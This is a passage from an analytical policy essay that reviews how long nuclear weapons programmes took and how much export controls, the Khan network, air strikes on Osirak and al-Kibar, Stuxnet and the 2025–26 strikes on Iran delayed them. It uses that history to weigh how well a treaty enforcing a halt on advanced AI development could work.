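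Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, objects to how Jo and Gartzke measured capacity and knowledge. Their capacity score counted indicators such as nitric acid production, vehicle assembly and experience with a research reactor, but did not require access to enriched uranium or plutonium. As a result, Trinidad and Tobago scored higher in 2001 than North Korea, which had already separated plutonium and would test a device five years later. To measure the spread of knowledge, they used the logarithm of years since 1938. That variable rises every year, so it cannot distinguish the spread of knowledge from anything else that changed over the same decades. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach later measured latent capacity more directly, with a dataset of the enrichment and reprocessing plants that countries had built.

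These models are also a weak basis for forecasts. Kaplow and Gartzke (2016), in *Predicting Proliferation*, note that most such studies set out to explain past proliferation rather than predict future cases. Because bomb programmes are rare, a characteristic can be strongly associated with past programmes and still do little to identify the next one.

### Help from abroad

The finding most relevant to a technology-denial regime concerns foreign help. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) studies "sensitive nuclear assistance". A state receives it when another state helps it design or build a weapon, supplies a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helps it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Research reactors, power reactors and scientific exchanges do not count. Kroenig identified twelve recipients, starting with China in 1958 and Israel in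 1959.

Kroenig's data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, or 5,901 country-years. Nine countries acquired the bomb in that period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. After controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors, he found that assistance raised the hazard of acquiring the bomb by 711 per cent. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, it raised the hazard by 338 per cent.

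The smaller figure is more useful for estimating delay, because it comes from comparing countries that were already trying. It implies that help multiplied the hazard by about 4.4, so with a constant hazard, withholding help would make the median programme 4.4 times as long. This is the closest these studies come to measuring a counterfactual delay, but it is very imprecise. Kroenig's standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from about 1.1 to 17 for this multiplier, so withholding help might have lengthened programmes by an eighth or made them many times longer.

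The count of programme-years also depends heavily on how programmes are coded. His sample uses Jo and Gartzke's definition and contains 398 country-years, nearly twice as many as Hymans's list. If countries leave the sample once they have the bomb, as is normal in hazard models, nine successes in 398 years imply a median time to success of about 31 years.

It is also hard to show that the help caused the success, because suppliers choose whom to help and may prefer governments that are likely to succeed anyway. Kroenig addressed this by matching recipients with similar countries that got no help, and the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200 per cent. But matching can balance only the characteristics that a researcher has measured, which do not include a leader's determination.

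Kroenig points out that Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive nuclear help, that both refused, and that it never built a bomb. Sagan's explanation is that President Nasser gave the programme little money or priority, partly because an ally of his main rival ran it. Both explanations fit the outcome, so a regression that codes Egypt as a country without a bomb cannot distinguish between them.

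Other researchers dispute how much foreign help achieves. Nine of Kroenig's twelve recipients had no bomb by 2000. Montgomery argues that the governments that seek help are often the least able to use it. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a published debate about his book, Hymans argues that help greatly benefits well-run programmes but does much less for badly run ones, and may even harm them. He cites statistical tests by Montgomery in support. In the same debate, Fuhrmann doubts that such harm is common and maintains that even civilian nuclear aid encourages proliferation. If Hymans and Montgomery are right, export controls delay a competent government more than an incompetent one, and an average across both would understate the delay to the competent one.

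### Why later programmes took longer

The slowdown is not seriously in dispute, and it contradicts the expectation that bombs would become easier to build as knowledge spread. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear weapons programme, wrote that a well-industrialised country could have a bomb less than three years after deciding to build one. Most of the programmes that began after 1970 even had the advantage of an existing research reactor.

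Sagan describes a 2006 engineering study in which Robert Harney and colleagues broke a uranium bomb project into 196 tasks. They estimated that a state with a stock of uranium concentrate would need about six and a half years to build its first weapons, or five in a crash programme. The early successes took about that long on average, and so did South Africa. Pakistan took more than eleven years longer than the normal estimate, and North Korea more than twenty. If the estimate suits those countries, controls delayed them by roughly the excess at most, because other causes also contributed to it. But the estimate is based on American experience, so a less industrialised country might have needed longer even without controls.

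Hymans attributes much of the slowdown to bad management. In his view, bomb projects run well when leaders win the commitment of scientists and engineers, give them resources and let them control their own work. Leaders in countries with strong, rule-bound institutions tend to do this. Where power is personal and the bureaucracy is weak, leaders interfere, promote loyalists and set arbitrary goals. Most of the early programmes were in countries with strong institutions, while most of the later ones were in countries with personal rule and weak bureaucracies.

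Hymans's main supporting case is Iraq, which spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. China, an apparent exception, built a bomb in nine years under Mao. Hymans argues that it succeeded because the general in charge, Nie Rongzhen, protected the scientists from political interference. The bomb came three years ahead of schedule and only two years before the Cultural Revolution, which sent leading scientists to work on farms.

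The reviewers in McAllister and colleagues accept that management matters but question how much it explains. Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union had the second-fastest programme despite its highly personal rule. He also thinks Hymans dismisses motivation too quickly, since the United States built its bomb during a world war. Gaurav Kampani points out that Saddam Hussein largely left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they achieved little. Kampani blames a shortage of skilled people, weak industry and an authoritarian chief scientist, and asks why the same state succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons. Hymans answers that institutions create tendencies that individuals can overcome. That is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to test, because he can attribute any exception to a good manager.

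Hymans gives export controls and inspections a smaller role, arguing in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that they were feeble until the early 1990s, when inspectors discovered the large Iraqi programme they had missed, and that the slowdown had begun long before then. The argument is strong for inspections but weaker for denial as a whole. Exporters agreed on their first common list of controlled items in 1974, and in 1976 American pressure stopped South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant, regardless of how well its programme was managed. Sagan adds that export controls grew stricter over the decades, so they hindered late starters more than early ones.

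The average may also have risen because weaker states were trying. Way and Weeks (2012) note in *Making it Personal* that earlier studies had repeatedly found little or no link between a country's type of government and its decision to pursue the bomb. According to Montgomery's summary, later research finds that personal dictatorships pursue the bomb more often than other governments and succeed less often. A change in which states try can raise the average duration even if controls delay no individual programme. Suppose strong states always need six years and weak ones always need seventeen. If only strong states try before 1970 and only weak ones afterwards, the average rises by eleven years.

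Poverty alone does not explain the weakness, since Hymans found that the countries that failed had a considerably higher average income per person at the start than those that succeeded. But income is a poor measure of the skills and industry that Kampani considers decisive, especially in oil exporters such as Libya and Iraq.

Some governments may also have worked slowly on purpose. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that the way a state pursues the bomb affects its chance of success. It can sprint openly, hide the work, or hedge by building up civilian technology and postponing the decision. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, expect states to choose among these partly according to how likely they are to be caught. If a government keeps a plant small or waits years to enrich uranium because it fears discovery,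 the non-proliferation regime has slowed it, even if no exporter ever refuses it anything. That time belongs in the counterfactual delay, but the datasets record it the same way as time lost to broken equipment.

The data are hard to reconcile with the idea that technical progress steadily shortens programmes, and they show that many governments failed even after years of effort. They cannot show how much of the slowdown came from controls, management, weaker states or caution, because all of these changed at about the same time and only ten programmes began after 1970. The causes also interact, since a country short of good engineers depends more on imports and an embargo therefore delays it longer.

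South Africa is the most useful comparison within the later group. It started its bomb programme in 1974, when controls were tightening, and had a device in five years. It scored higher than the United States on an index of government capacity that Hymans used. One case proves little, but it suggests that a well-run state could still build a bomb quickly after 1970. This matters for an AI halt because the United States and China, the countries best placed to break one, have far more technical capacity than Libya or North Korea had.

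### The states that never started

Denial can also work by persuading a government not to start a bomb programme. If Germany or Japan decides against the bomb because it fears sanctions or losing an ally's protection, it adds no programme-years to Hymans's list. A study of how long programmes lasted therefore misses part of what the regime achieved.

Robichaud writes in *Asterisk* that sanctions have a mixed record in hard cases but that the prospect of them has deterred other states. Nicholas Miller developed this argument in a 2014 study of American sanctions policy, arguing that the threat of sanctions mainly deters countries that depend on the United States. The governments that go ahead with a bomb programme are therefore mostly those with less to lose. Sanctions then look ineffective because the United States imposes them mainly on the countries least likely to give in.

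The same selection distorts the durations, and could make them either longer or shorter. Deterrence keeps less determined governments out of the sample, so the rest should be willing to spend more and persist longer. It also keeps out many rich, well-run allies of the United States, so isolated and badly governed states make up more of the sample. Michael Chase, another reviewer of Hymans's book, concludes that Japan and South Korea would be among the countries most likely to build a bomb quickly if they ever decided to. The long durations since 1970 come from a sample that excludes both countries, so those durations probably overstate how long a capable state would need under the same controls.

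## Gas centrifuges: what twenty national programmes show about export controls

Bomb programmes differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate how export controls affect their length. The gas centrifuge allows a narrower comparison, because governments have tried since 1960 to stop this one machine from spreading, and about twenty countries have developed or obtained it.

### From gaseous diffusion to the centrifuge

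A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a cylinder of gaseous uranium compound at very high speed. The spinning pushes the slightly heavier uranium-238 outwards. Each machine enriches the gas only a little, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade, in which each stage enriches the gas further.

The older method, gaseous diffusion, forced the gas repeatedly through porous barriers and needed enormous plants. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). A centrifuge plant able to make uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

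By 1970, centrifuges were also the cheapest way to make reactor fuel, as Kemp writes in a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense* (Sokolski, 2014).

Centrifuge plants are also hard to find. Satellites can usually detect a reactor's heat, and reactors release chemical and radioactive traces. According to Kemp's chapter, centrifuge plants have no such signatures. The Soviet Union opened its first one in 1957, and the United States learned of it 34 years later, when Russia disclosed it. Montgomery thinks these plants are somewhat easier to find than Kemp suggests, since the heat from a building full of centrifuges probably helped reveal a covert North Korean site at Kangson.

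### Keeping the centrifuge secret

The United States came close to developing the centrifuge during the Second World War. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, recounts that in 1941 the American bomb project gave centrifuge research nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion. The project dropped the centrifuge in 1944 because its researchers could not make it run reliably. Captured Austrian and German scientists, working with Soviet colleagues, solved the reliability problems by 1953. The Soviet Union released the captured scientists in 1956, and they took their knowledge home.

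One of them, the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe, reproduced the Soviet machine at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. The US Atomic Energy Commission paid for the work and then let his reports become public.

By then, American officials had already blocked one country's purchase of centrifuges. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes how Brazil tried in 1954 to buy three low-capacity machines from a firm in West Germany, which the Allies still occupied. The State Department had the sale blocked. West Germany soon regained control of its exports, and a few years later Brazil obtained the machines, which an American official considered "slightly obsolete" by 1960.

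Zippe's results turned a minor concern about centrifuges into a major one. In February 1960 the commission's research director told other agencies that twenty countries could build a centrifuge plant making enough uranium for about ten bombs a year. The United States then asked West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to classify their new centrifuge research. By early 1961 all four governments were keeping such work secret under an informal understanding, later known as the gentlemen's agreement.

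The officials involved were unsure that secrecy would work. John McCone, the commission's chairman, told a congressional committee that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but was "worth trying". British experts pointed out that anyone could already use published work to build centrifuges that were inefficient but could still make bomb material. The negotiations leaked, and in October 1960 *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* reported on their front pages that a cheap route to the bomb might exist.

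The four governments guarded later advances closely. Burr reports that by the end of 1966 only about 600 Americans had ever held clearance for centrifuge secrets, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and roughly half a million for nuclear weapons. But the basic design was already public. By the count in Kemp's chapter, nine countries had successful programmes within about a decade of the first classification efforts.

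Other American policies increased the demand for centrifuges. To limit the spread of plutonium, the United States promoted reactors that were poorly suited to making it for weapons, but these needed enriched uranium. In 1973 it briefly stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium because it feared it could not meet demand, and its customers saw how much they depended on a single supplier. Some had already begun to reduce that dependence. West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together, and their industrial partners founded the company Urenco the next year, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*.

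Export controls supplemented secrecy from the mid-1970s, when supplier governments began to agree on common lists of nuclear goods. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every member state to adopt such controls. Some governments also use catch-all controls, which forbid the sale of any item, however ordinary, if there is reason to believe it will help a weapons programme.

### Kemp's comparison of twenty programmes

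In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that technology controls can no longer stop a country from building centrifuges. He compared the histories of twenty national programmes, drawing on formerly secret American and British studies. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that he also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

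The twenty include all ten countries that have built nuclear weapons. The others are Sweden, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Japan, Australia, Brazil, Libya, Iraq and Iran. Kemp's chapter reports that seventeen began with small, simple machines that export rules do not effectively control. Without foreign assistance, fourteen of the twenty developed such machines to a level suitable for making weapons. They used "only a minimum of technical and human resources", as quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could now do the same.

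The chapter gives details of the best-documented programmes.

| Programme | Began | Technical staff | Time taken | Point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1960 | 15 at most | about 15 months | design ready for mass production |
| United Kingdom | 1960 | 15 at most | about 15 months | design ready for mass production |
| Australia | 1965 | 3, later up to 6 | almost 6 years | working cascade |
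| Average where dates are known | mostly 1960s and 1970s | varied | 25 months, give or take 11 | design ready for mass production |

Fifteen people working for fifteen months is about 19 person-years. Australia's programme, the slowest independent one on record, took six people six years, or only 36 person-years. Both figures are upper limits, because the teams were not always at full strength.

Kemp estimated in 2014 that a plant able to supply one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million. In the chapter he puts the machines alone at under $10 million, and says that the building, piping and control systems might cost more than the centrifuges. He based the price of the machines on what a German company charged for a small batch in 1959, adjusted for inflation, so his estimate shows what an efficient builder could achieve rather than what a real plant cost. Iraq spent about $1 billion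 on enrichment, roughly fifty times Kemp's $20 million, though that included methods other than centrifuges.

Kemp concludes that governments should try to change the reasons why states want nuclear weapons, such as fear of an enemy or a desire for status. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, notes in a sympathetic account, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, that Kemp still thinks controls have some effect, because they force states to develop the centrifuge themselves and solve problems as they arise. Controls can also keep a state from building high-performance centrifuges. But catch-all controls work only once somebody has discovered the programme and most governments agree that it is meant for weapons.

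His numbers vary a little between accounts. MIT News and Nextgov mention 21 programmes, and Jenkins counts thirteen independent successes. The chapter says that all twenty countries acquired centrifuges, but a note says that Libya's programme never succeeded. The totals depend on how one defines success and assistance, but these differences would not change the conclusion.

The definition of assistance matters most. Almost all of the programmes that began after 1960 drew on the reports the United States had released. Britain received the technology directly from the United States, and West Germany hired two of the scientists who had worked on the Soviet machine. Most of these countries therefore worked from a design that others had shown to work. Their success is good evidence that export controls are weak once a design is public, but it does not show how long a country would have needed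 to invent the machine.

The average of 25 months also covers only part of the work. A country that wants a bomb must then manufacture thousands of machines and run them together. Union Carbide, which managed Oak Ridge, secretly estimated how long the whole job would take. Its figures appear in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

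| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, knowing about US work | 1964 estimate, without that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced industry, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| Limited industry, such as Brazil or Israel | 6.5 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| Little industry, such as Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment | could not do it |

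Union Carbide's engineers built a working cascade between the two estimates, and the company then lengthened its forecasts for most countries. Kemp cites the secret studies to support his argument, and they do support the claim that many countries could build and conceal a centrifuge plant. But they imply delays of five to nine years, even for countries that nobody was trying to stop. According to the studies, the least industrialised countries could not build a plant without help, though Kemp would reply that far more countries have the necessary industry today.

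Kemp's average also leaves out programmes that never produced a working machine, so it has the same bias as an average of successful bomb programmes.

### The four programmes that relied on imports

Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, study the countries that wanted weapons and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Roughly two dozen countries had pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years, and almost all of them "depended importantly on foreign supplies". Centrifuge parts dominate the known cases of illegal nuclear trade. The three expect developing countries to keep smuggling, and note that even industrial countries seldom try to make every component themselves. They therefore recommend stricter and more universal export controls.

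Four of Kemp's twenty countries are the main evidence for this view.

| Country | Centrifuge work began | Main foreign source | First working cascade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | about 1974–75 | stolen Urenco designs, European suppliers | about 1979, on a small scale | output sufficient for weapons by about 1983 |
| Iraq | 1987 | German engineers and suppliers | none | single machines under test when war stopped the work in 1991 |
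| Libya | early 1980s, relaunched in 1995 | a German engineer, then the Khan network from 1997 | nine test machines in 2002, without uranium | abandoned in 2003 |
| Iran | 1985 | Khan network from 1987 | 2006, with 164 machines | large enrichment programme |

The dates are approximate, since all four governments hid their early work. Pakistan needed eight or nine years to produce bomb material in useful amounts. Iran took about 21 years to get a modest-sized cascade running, though it suspended work for part of that time under an agreement with European governments. Libya worked on centrifuges intermittently for about two decades and never enriched any uranium with them.

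Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, connects three of these programmes. In 1975 he stole designs and lists of suppliers and took them to Pakistan, where he came to lead the enrichment programme. His organisation bought parts through a network of companies and engineers in Europe and elsewhere. From the late 1980s it sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and offered them to Iraq and Syria. The secrecy the four governments had agreed on in 1960 therefore failed to protect even their later designs. According to the National Security Archive, American efforts to stop Pakistan were half-hearted because the United States had other priorities in the Cold War.

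Montgomery argues that these sales slowed the spread of the bomb rather than speeding it up. A country that obtains a blueprint still has to learn to use it, and much of what engineers know comes from practice and is never written down. Khan's plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain why the designers had made their choices. Urenco had abandoned the design before he stole it. Pakistan had been working on a simpler machine, and had to change its plans for the whole enrichment plant when it switched to Khan's. Libya and Iran received the same difficult design, along with used and broken parts. Khan said that neither country had the infrastructure, trained people or technical knowledge it needed.

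The network also exposed its customers, because they all bought similar parts and intelligence agencies learned what to look for. By 2000 the United States and Britain knew that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, intercepted with centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its programme two months later. What Western agencies learned about the technology also helped them sabotage Iran's centrifuges. Montgomery therefore calls the spread of centrifuges a "nonproliferation success". He expects other new technologies, such as 3D printing, to have little net effect on proliferation, because they are hard to absorb and governments respond with new controls.

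North Korea made better use of Khan's help. It chose a later centrifuge design and made the parts itself, probably by 2009. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's network did not bring that test forward.

Kemp agrees that Khan's designs held back the countries that bought them, but draws a different lesson. According to Montgomery, Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while independent programmes with simpler machines took two on average. If so, the stolen design delayed Pakistan by about four years, and it might have had a working machine sooner if the Dutch firm had prevented the theft. In his chapter, Kemp writes that Pakistan, Iran, Libya and Iraq all had their own centrifuge programmes before they turned to the black market. He warns that if governments shut down the smugglers, future programmes may develop their own machines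 instead, and that this would be faster and harder to detect.

The difference of four years is uncertain. The average of two years comes largely from countries with stronger industry than Pakistan had in the 1970s. Australia needed almost six years to get a cascade running, though with a tiny team. Governments also tend to look for outside help when they doubt their own engineers, so slow programmes would tend to have imported designs even if the designs did not slow them down. Some foreign help also sped up the work, as Kemp himself says experienced German engineers did in Iraq and South Africa.

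In its 1964 estimate, Union Carbide classed Pakistan among the countries with little industry, and thought such a country would need about nine years with foreign advisers, imported equipment and knowledge of American work. Pakistan began a decade later and took eight or nine years. It had many foreign suppliers, but also had to evade export controls. Either the controls delayed Pakistan little, or the delay roughly offset the time saved by ten years of industrial progress and Khan's stolen documents. We can't tell which from a single case.

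Management was also a problem. Kemp told MIT News that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have been held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions, and that barriers to technology can make these institutional weaknesses worse. His view of these countries is close to Hymans's.

### A fixed barrier and rising industry

Kemp's argument implies that denial becomes less effective with time. The amount of enriched uranium needed for a simple bomb does not change, so a centrifuge that was good enough in 1960 is still good enough. Meanwhile, ordinary factories get better tools, engineers have computers, and more of the relevant science is published. Kemp told MIT News that technology was once a real barrier but slowly stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s.

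A simple model shows how this limits the delay. Suppose that making a machine requires an industrial capability *R*, that a country now has a lower capability *S*, and that its capability grows at a steady rate *g* each year. Without imports, the country must wait

*t = ln(R ÷ S) ÷ g*

years until it can make the machine itself. A country that has half the necessary capability and improves by 4 per cent a year needs about 17 years. One that starts with a quarter needs about 35. A country that already has the capability can start at once, and an embargo then costs it only the extra time that home development takes compared with buying. The figures are only illustrations, since nobody measures industrial capability on such a scale. But they show why the same embargo can delay one country for decades and another hardly at all, and why its effect shrinks as industry spreads.

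The history of the centrifuge supports part of this model. More countries did become able to build the machine, but the first practical designs did not depend on better factories. In work from 2012 that Wellerstein quotes, Kemp found that engineers had invented most of the solutions around 1900. The American wartime programme failed because its researchers never fully developed their design, not because of "the limitations of manufacturing or the technology of the day". The barrier was therefore a lack of knowledge, and it fell quickly in the 1950s once a few people had solved the problem and begun to travel.

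Kemp's figures also don't show that the work has become faster. Most of the programmes he dates are from the 1960s and 1970s, and two of the quickest began in 1960. He infers from improvements in tools and publications that a country could do better now. This is reasonable, but few recent independent programmes are known that could confirm it. If he is right about secrecy, there may be some that nobody has found.

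Other enrichment methods have stayed difficult. An American programme to enrich uranium with lasers ended in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion in spending, according to Acton in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. General industrial progress over those years did not make the method commercially viable. Time helps imitators most when a working design already exists and ordinary workshops can build it.

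Advanced AI chips do not yet meet the second condition. Only a few firms can make them, so a country without imports might have to wait much longer for its own chips than Sweden or Australia did for centrifuges. But unlike the barrier to a bomb, the barrier to dangerous AI is not fixed. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed to a third each year, a covert project with half the necessary chips would have enough in about seven and a half months (ln 2 ÷ ln 3 years) without obtaining any more.

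## Bombing and sabotage: how much time attacks on programmes bought

Governments have sometimes attacked a programme's plants when secrecy and export controls failed to stop it. The draft AI agreement also allows such attacks as a last resort, and MIRI cites the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, summarise their study of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks caused less delay, because the attackers missed their targets or did not know where the important plants were. Only two of the attacks took place in peacetime, Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007, so the finding about peacetime attacks depends on how one judges those two cases.

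### Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the attack had delayed Iraq's bomb by up to 15 years. Iran Watch's *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action* puts the delay at "several years". In 2005 Reiter argued in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the attack did not substantially delay Iraq and may even have sped it up.

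They disagree partly because nobody knows how much plutonium the reactor would have made. The last column below shows how long the reactor would have taken, under each estimate, to make 8 kilograms, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
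| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the attack | 25 kg | 4 months |

Iraq would also have had to escape supervision, and Reiter doubts that it could. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously. Diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times and using extra fuel that only France supplied.

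After the attack, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison to work on the programme, and Jafar later ran it. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and planned to build 1,000. At that time, Jafar expected Iraq to have enough uranium for a bomb in 1993 or 1994, but the Gulf War stopped the work in 1991.

These dates allow a rough estimate of the delay. If the reactor had started up in 1982 and nobody had stopped Iraq from misusing it, Iraq would have had enough plutonium for a bomb in 1986 by its own scientists' figure, which puts the delay at seven or eight years. The Israeli figure gives ten or eleven years, still less than Barak's fifteen. But if France or the inspectors would have stopped the diversion, the reactor would never have produced a bomb and destroying it gained no time. In that case the attack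 may even have sped Iraq up, since Reiter thinks Iraq would probably have started its secret programme later without it. He adds that Iraq would probably not have had a weapon by 1991 in any case, because its scientists had not yet solved several problems of bomb design.

Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was nearly able to build a bomb. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, she writes that Iraq wanted Osirak mainly to gain experience for a later reactor that no one would inspect.

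Reiter reports that after the attack the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Other accounts agree that it grew, but $10 billion is about ten times the spending Hymans reports. Much of the detailed testimony comes from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom a former weapons inspector accused of exaggerating. Hamza also reports that in December 1979 Saddam gave an order to build a bomb. If he is right about that, Iraq already had some kind of weapons programme, and the attack enlarged it rather than creating it.

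### Syria's reactor, 2007

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American officials later identified it as a nearly complete reactor, built with North Korean help, and the CIA's director said it could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs within a year of full operation. But the officials had not found a plant to separate the plutonium, so Syria was probably further from a bomb than his estimate suggests.

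Syria has not built another reactor in the 19 years since the strike, but the strike does not explain all of that time, because a civil war began in 2011 and the government lost control of much of the region around the site. Hymans dates the programme from 2001, so Syria would have needed about six years to replace what it lost if it had started again at once and worked at the same pace. Six years is a reasonable central estimate of the delay, although it could have been longer because Syria might not have found anyone willing to sell it a second reactor.

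Fuhrmann and Kreps argue that Israel could do so much damage with single raids because Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place and relied on foreign suppliers. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after 1981. Israel also struck long before either country was close to a bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps see a dilemma here, because early attacks delay a programme most but are the hardest to justify under international law.

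### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. It took over the equipment that controlled the centrifuges and changed their speed until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it.

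Officials in the Obama administration estimated that the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Evidence from the plant supports a smaller effect. IAEA inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges, and David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security inferred from their reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 machines around the end of 2009. Losing a ninth of the machines would not by itself cause a two-year delay, and Iran's output of enriched uranium rose during 2010. The officials' figure is plausible only if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster, or if its engineers lost a long time looking for faults in machines that had none. The analyst Ivanka Barzashka later argued that the worm had done little to slow enrichment. Once the worm was discovered, Iran could defend itself against the same method.

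### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. The Institute for Science and International Security judged in its *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* that the attacks had "effectively destroyed" Iran's centrifuge enrichment programme. The institute later counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

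Estimates of the delay nevertheless ranged from a few months to five years. The longest comes from an Israeli columnist, Ben-Yishai (2026), who wrote *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* after a second round of attacks. The most detailed comes from American intelligence agencies, as reported by Reuters in May 2026 in *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, which the Miami Herald published.

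| Estimate by | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency (preliminary) | June 2025 | a few months |
| CIA director | June 2025 | years to rebuild key facilities |
| Pentagon spokesman | July 2025 | one to two years |
| US intelligence agencies | summer 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | time to a bomb rose from 3–6 months to 9–12 months |
| Ben-Yishai | June 2026 | three to five years |

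The intelligence agencies' figures imply a delay of three to nine months, or about six months comparing midpoints. That is a very short delay for an attack that disabled every centrifuge Iran had installed at those plants.

The uranium Iran had already enriched explains most of this. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms at 60 per cent uranium-235, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Enrichment is hardest at the start, when an operator must process a huge quantity of natural uranium to concentrate a little uranium-235. Uranium at 60 per cent has already had 98 or 99 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, by the standard measure of enrichment effort. A small hidden plant could do the rest. Most of the stock is in cylinders the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

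The longer estimates may measure the time Iran needs to restore its whole programme rather than to make one bomb. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* points out that making a bomb from the leftover material would take less time. Iran could therefore be less than a year from one bomb and several years from restoring the programme.

The agencies' figure is also a breakout time, which is counted only from the day Iran decides to build a bomb. Iran denies wanting one, and the agencies believe it stopped developing a warhead in 2003. If Iran did not intend to build a bomb, the strikes lengthened its breakout time without delaying a weapon. If the strikes persuaded Iranian leaders that they need a bomb, the attack could on balance speed up Iran's progress towards one, as Reiter suspects bombing did in Iraq.

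The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. After two months of war the American estimate had not changed, partly because American aircraft had concentrated on conventional forces. Albright's institute saw more progress, finding in May that the attacks had badly damaged the sites where Iran could develop the weapon itself and had killed important staff (Vilches Arguello 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). The two assessments are compatible if Iran would be delayed by obtaining fissile material rather than by designing a bomb, or if the agencies had not yet allowed for the loss of staff.

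A preliminary peace deal in June did not hold, and American strikes were under way again in July. Since then the evidence has become worse. In November the IAEA's director told its board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at an undamaged power station. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had not seen the bombed sites for almost 18 months and that Iran had not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Inspectors' regular counts made it possible to check the claims about Stuxnet,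 but no such counts are available for these sites since June 2025.

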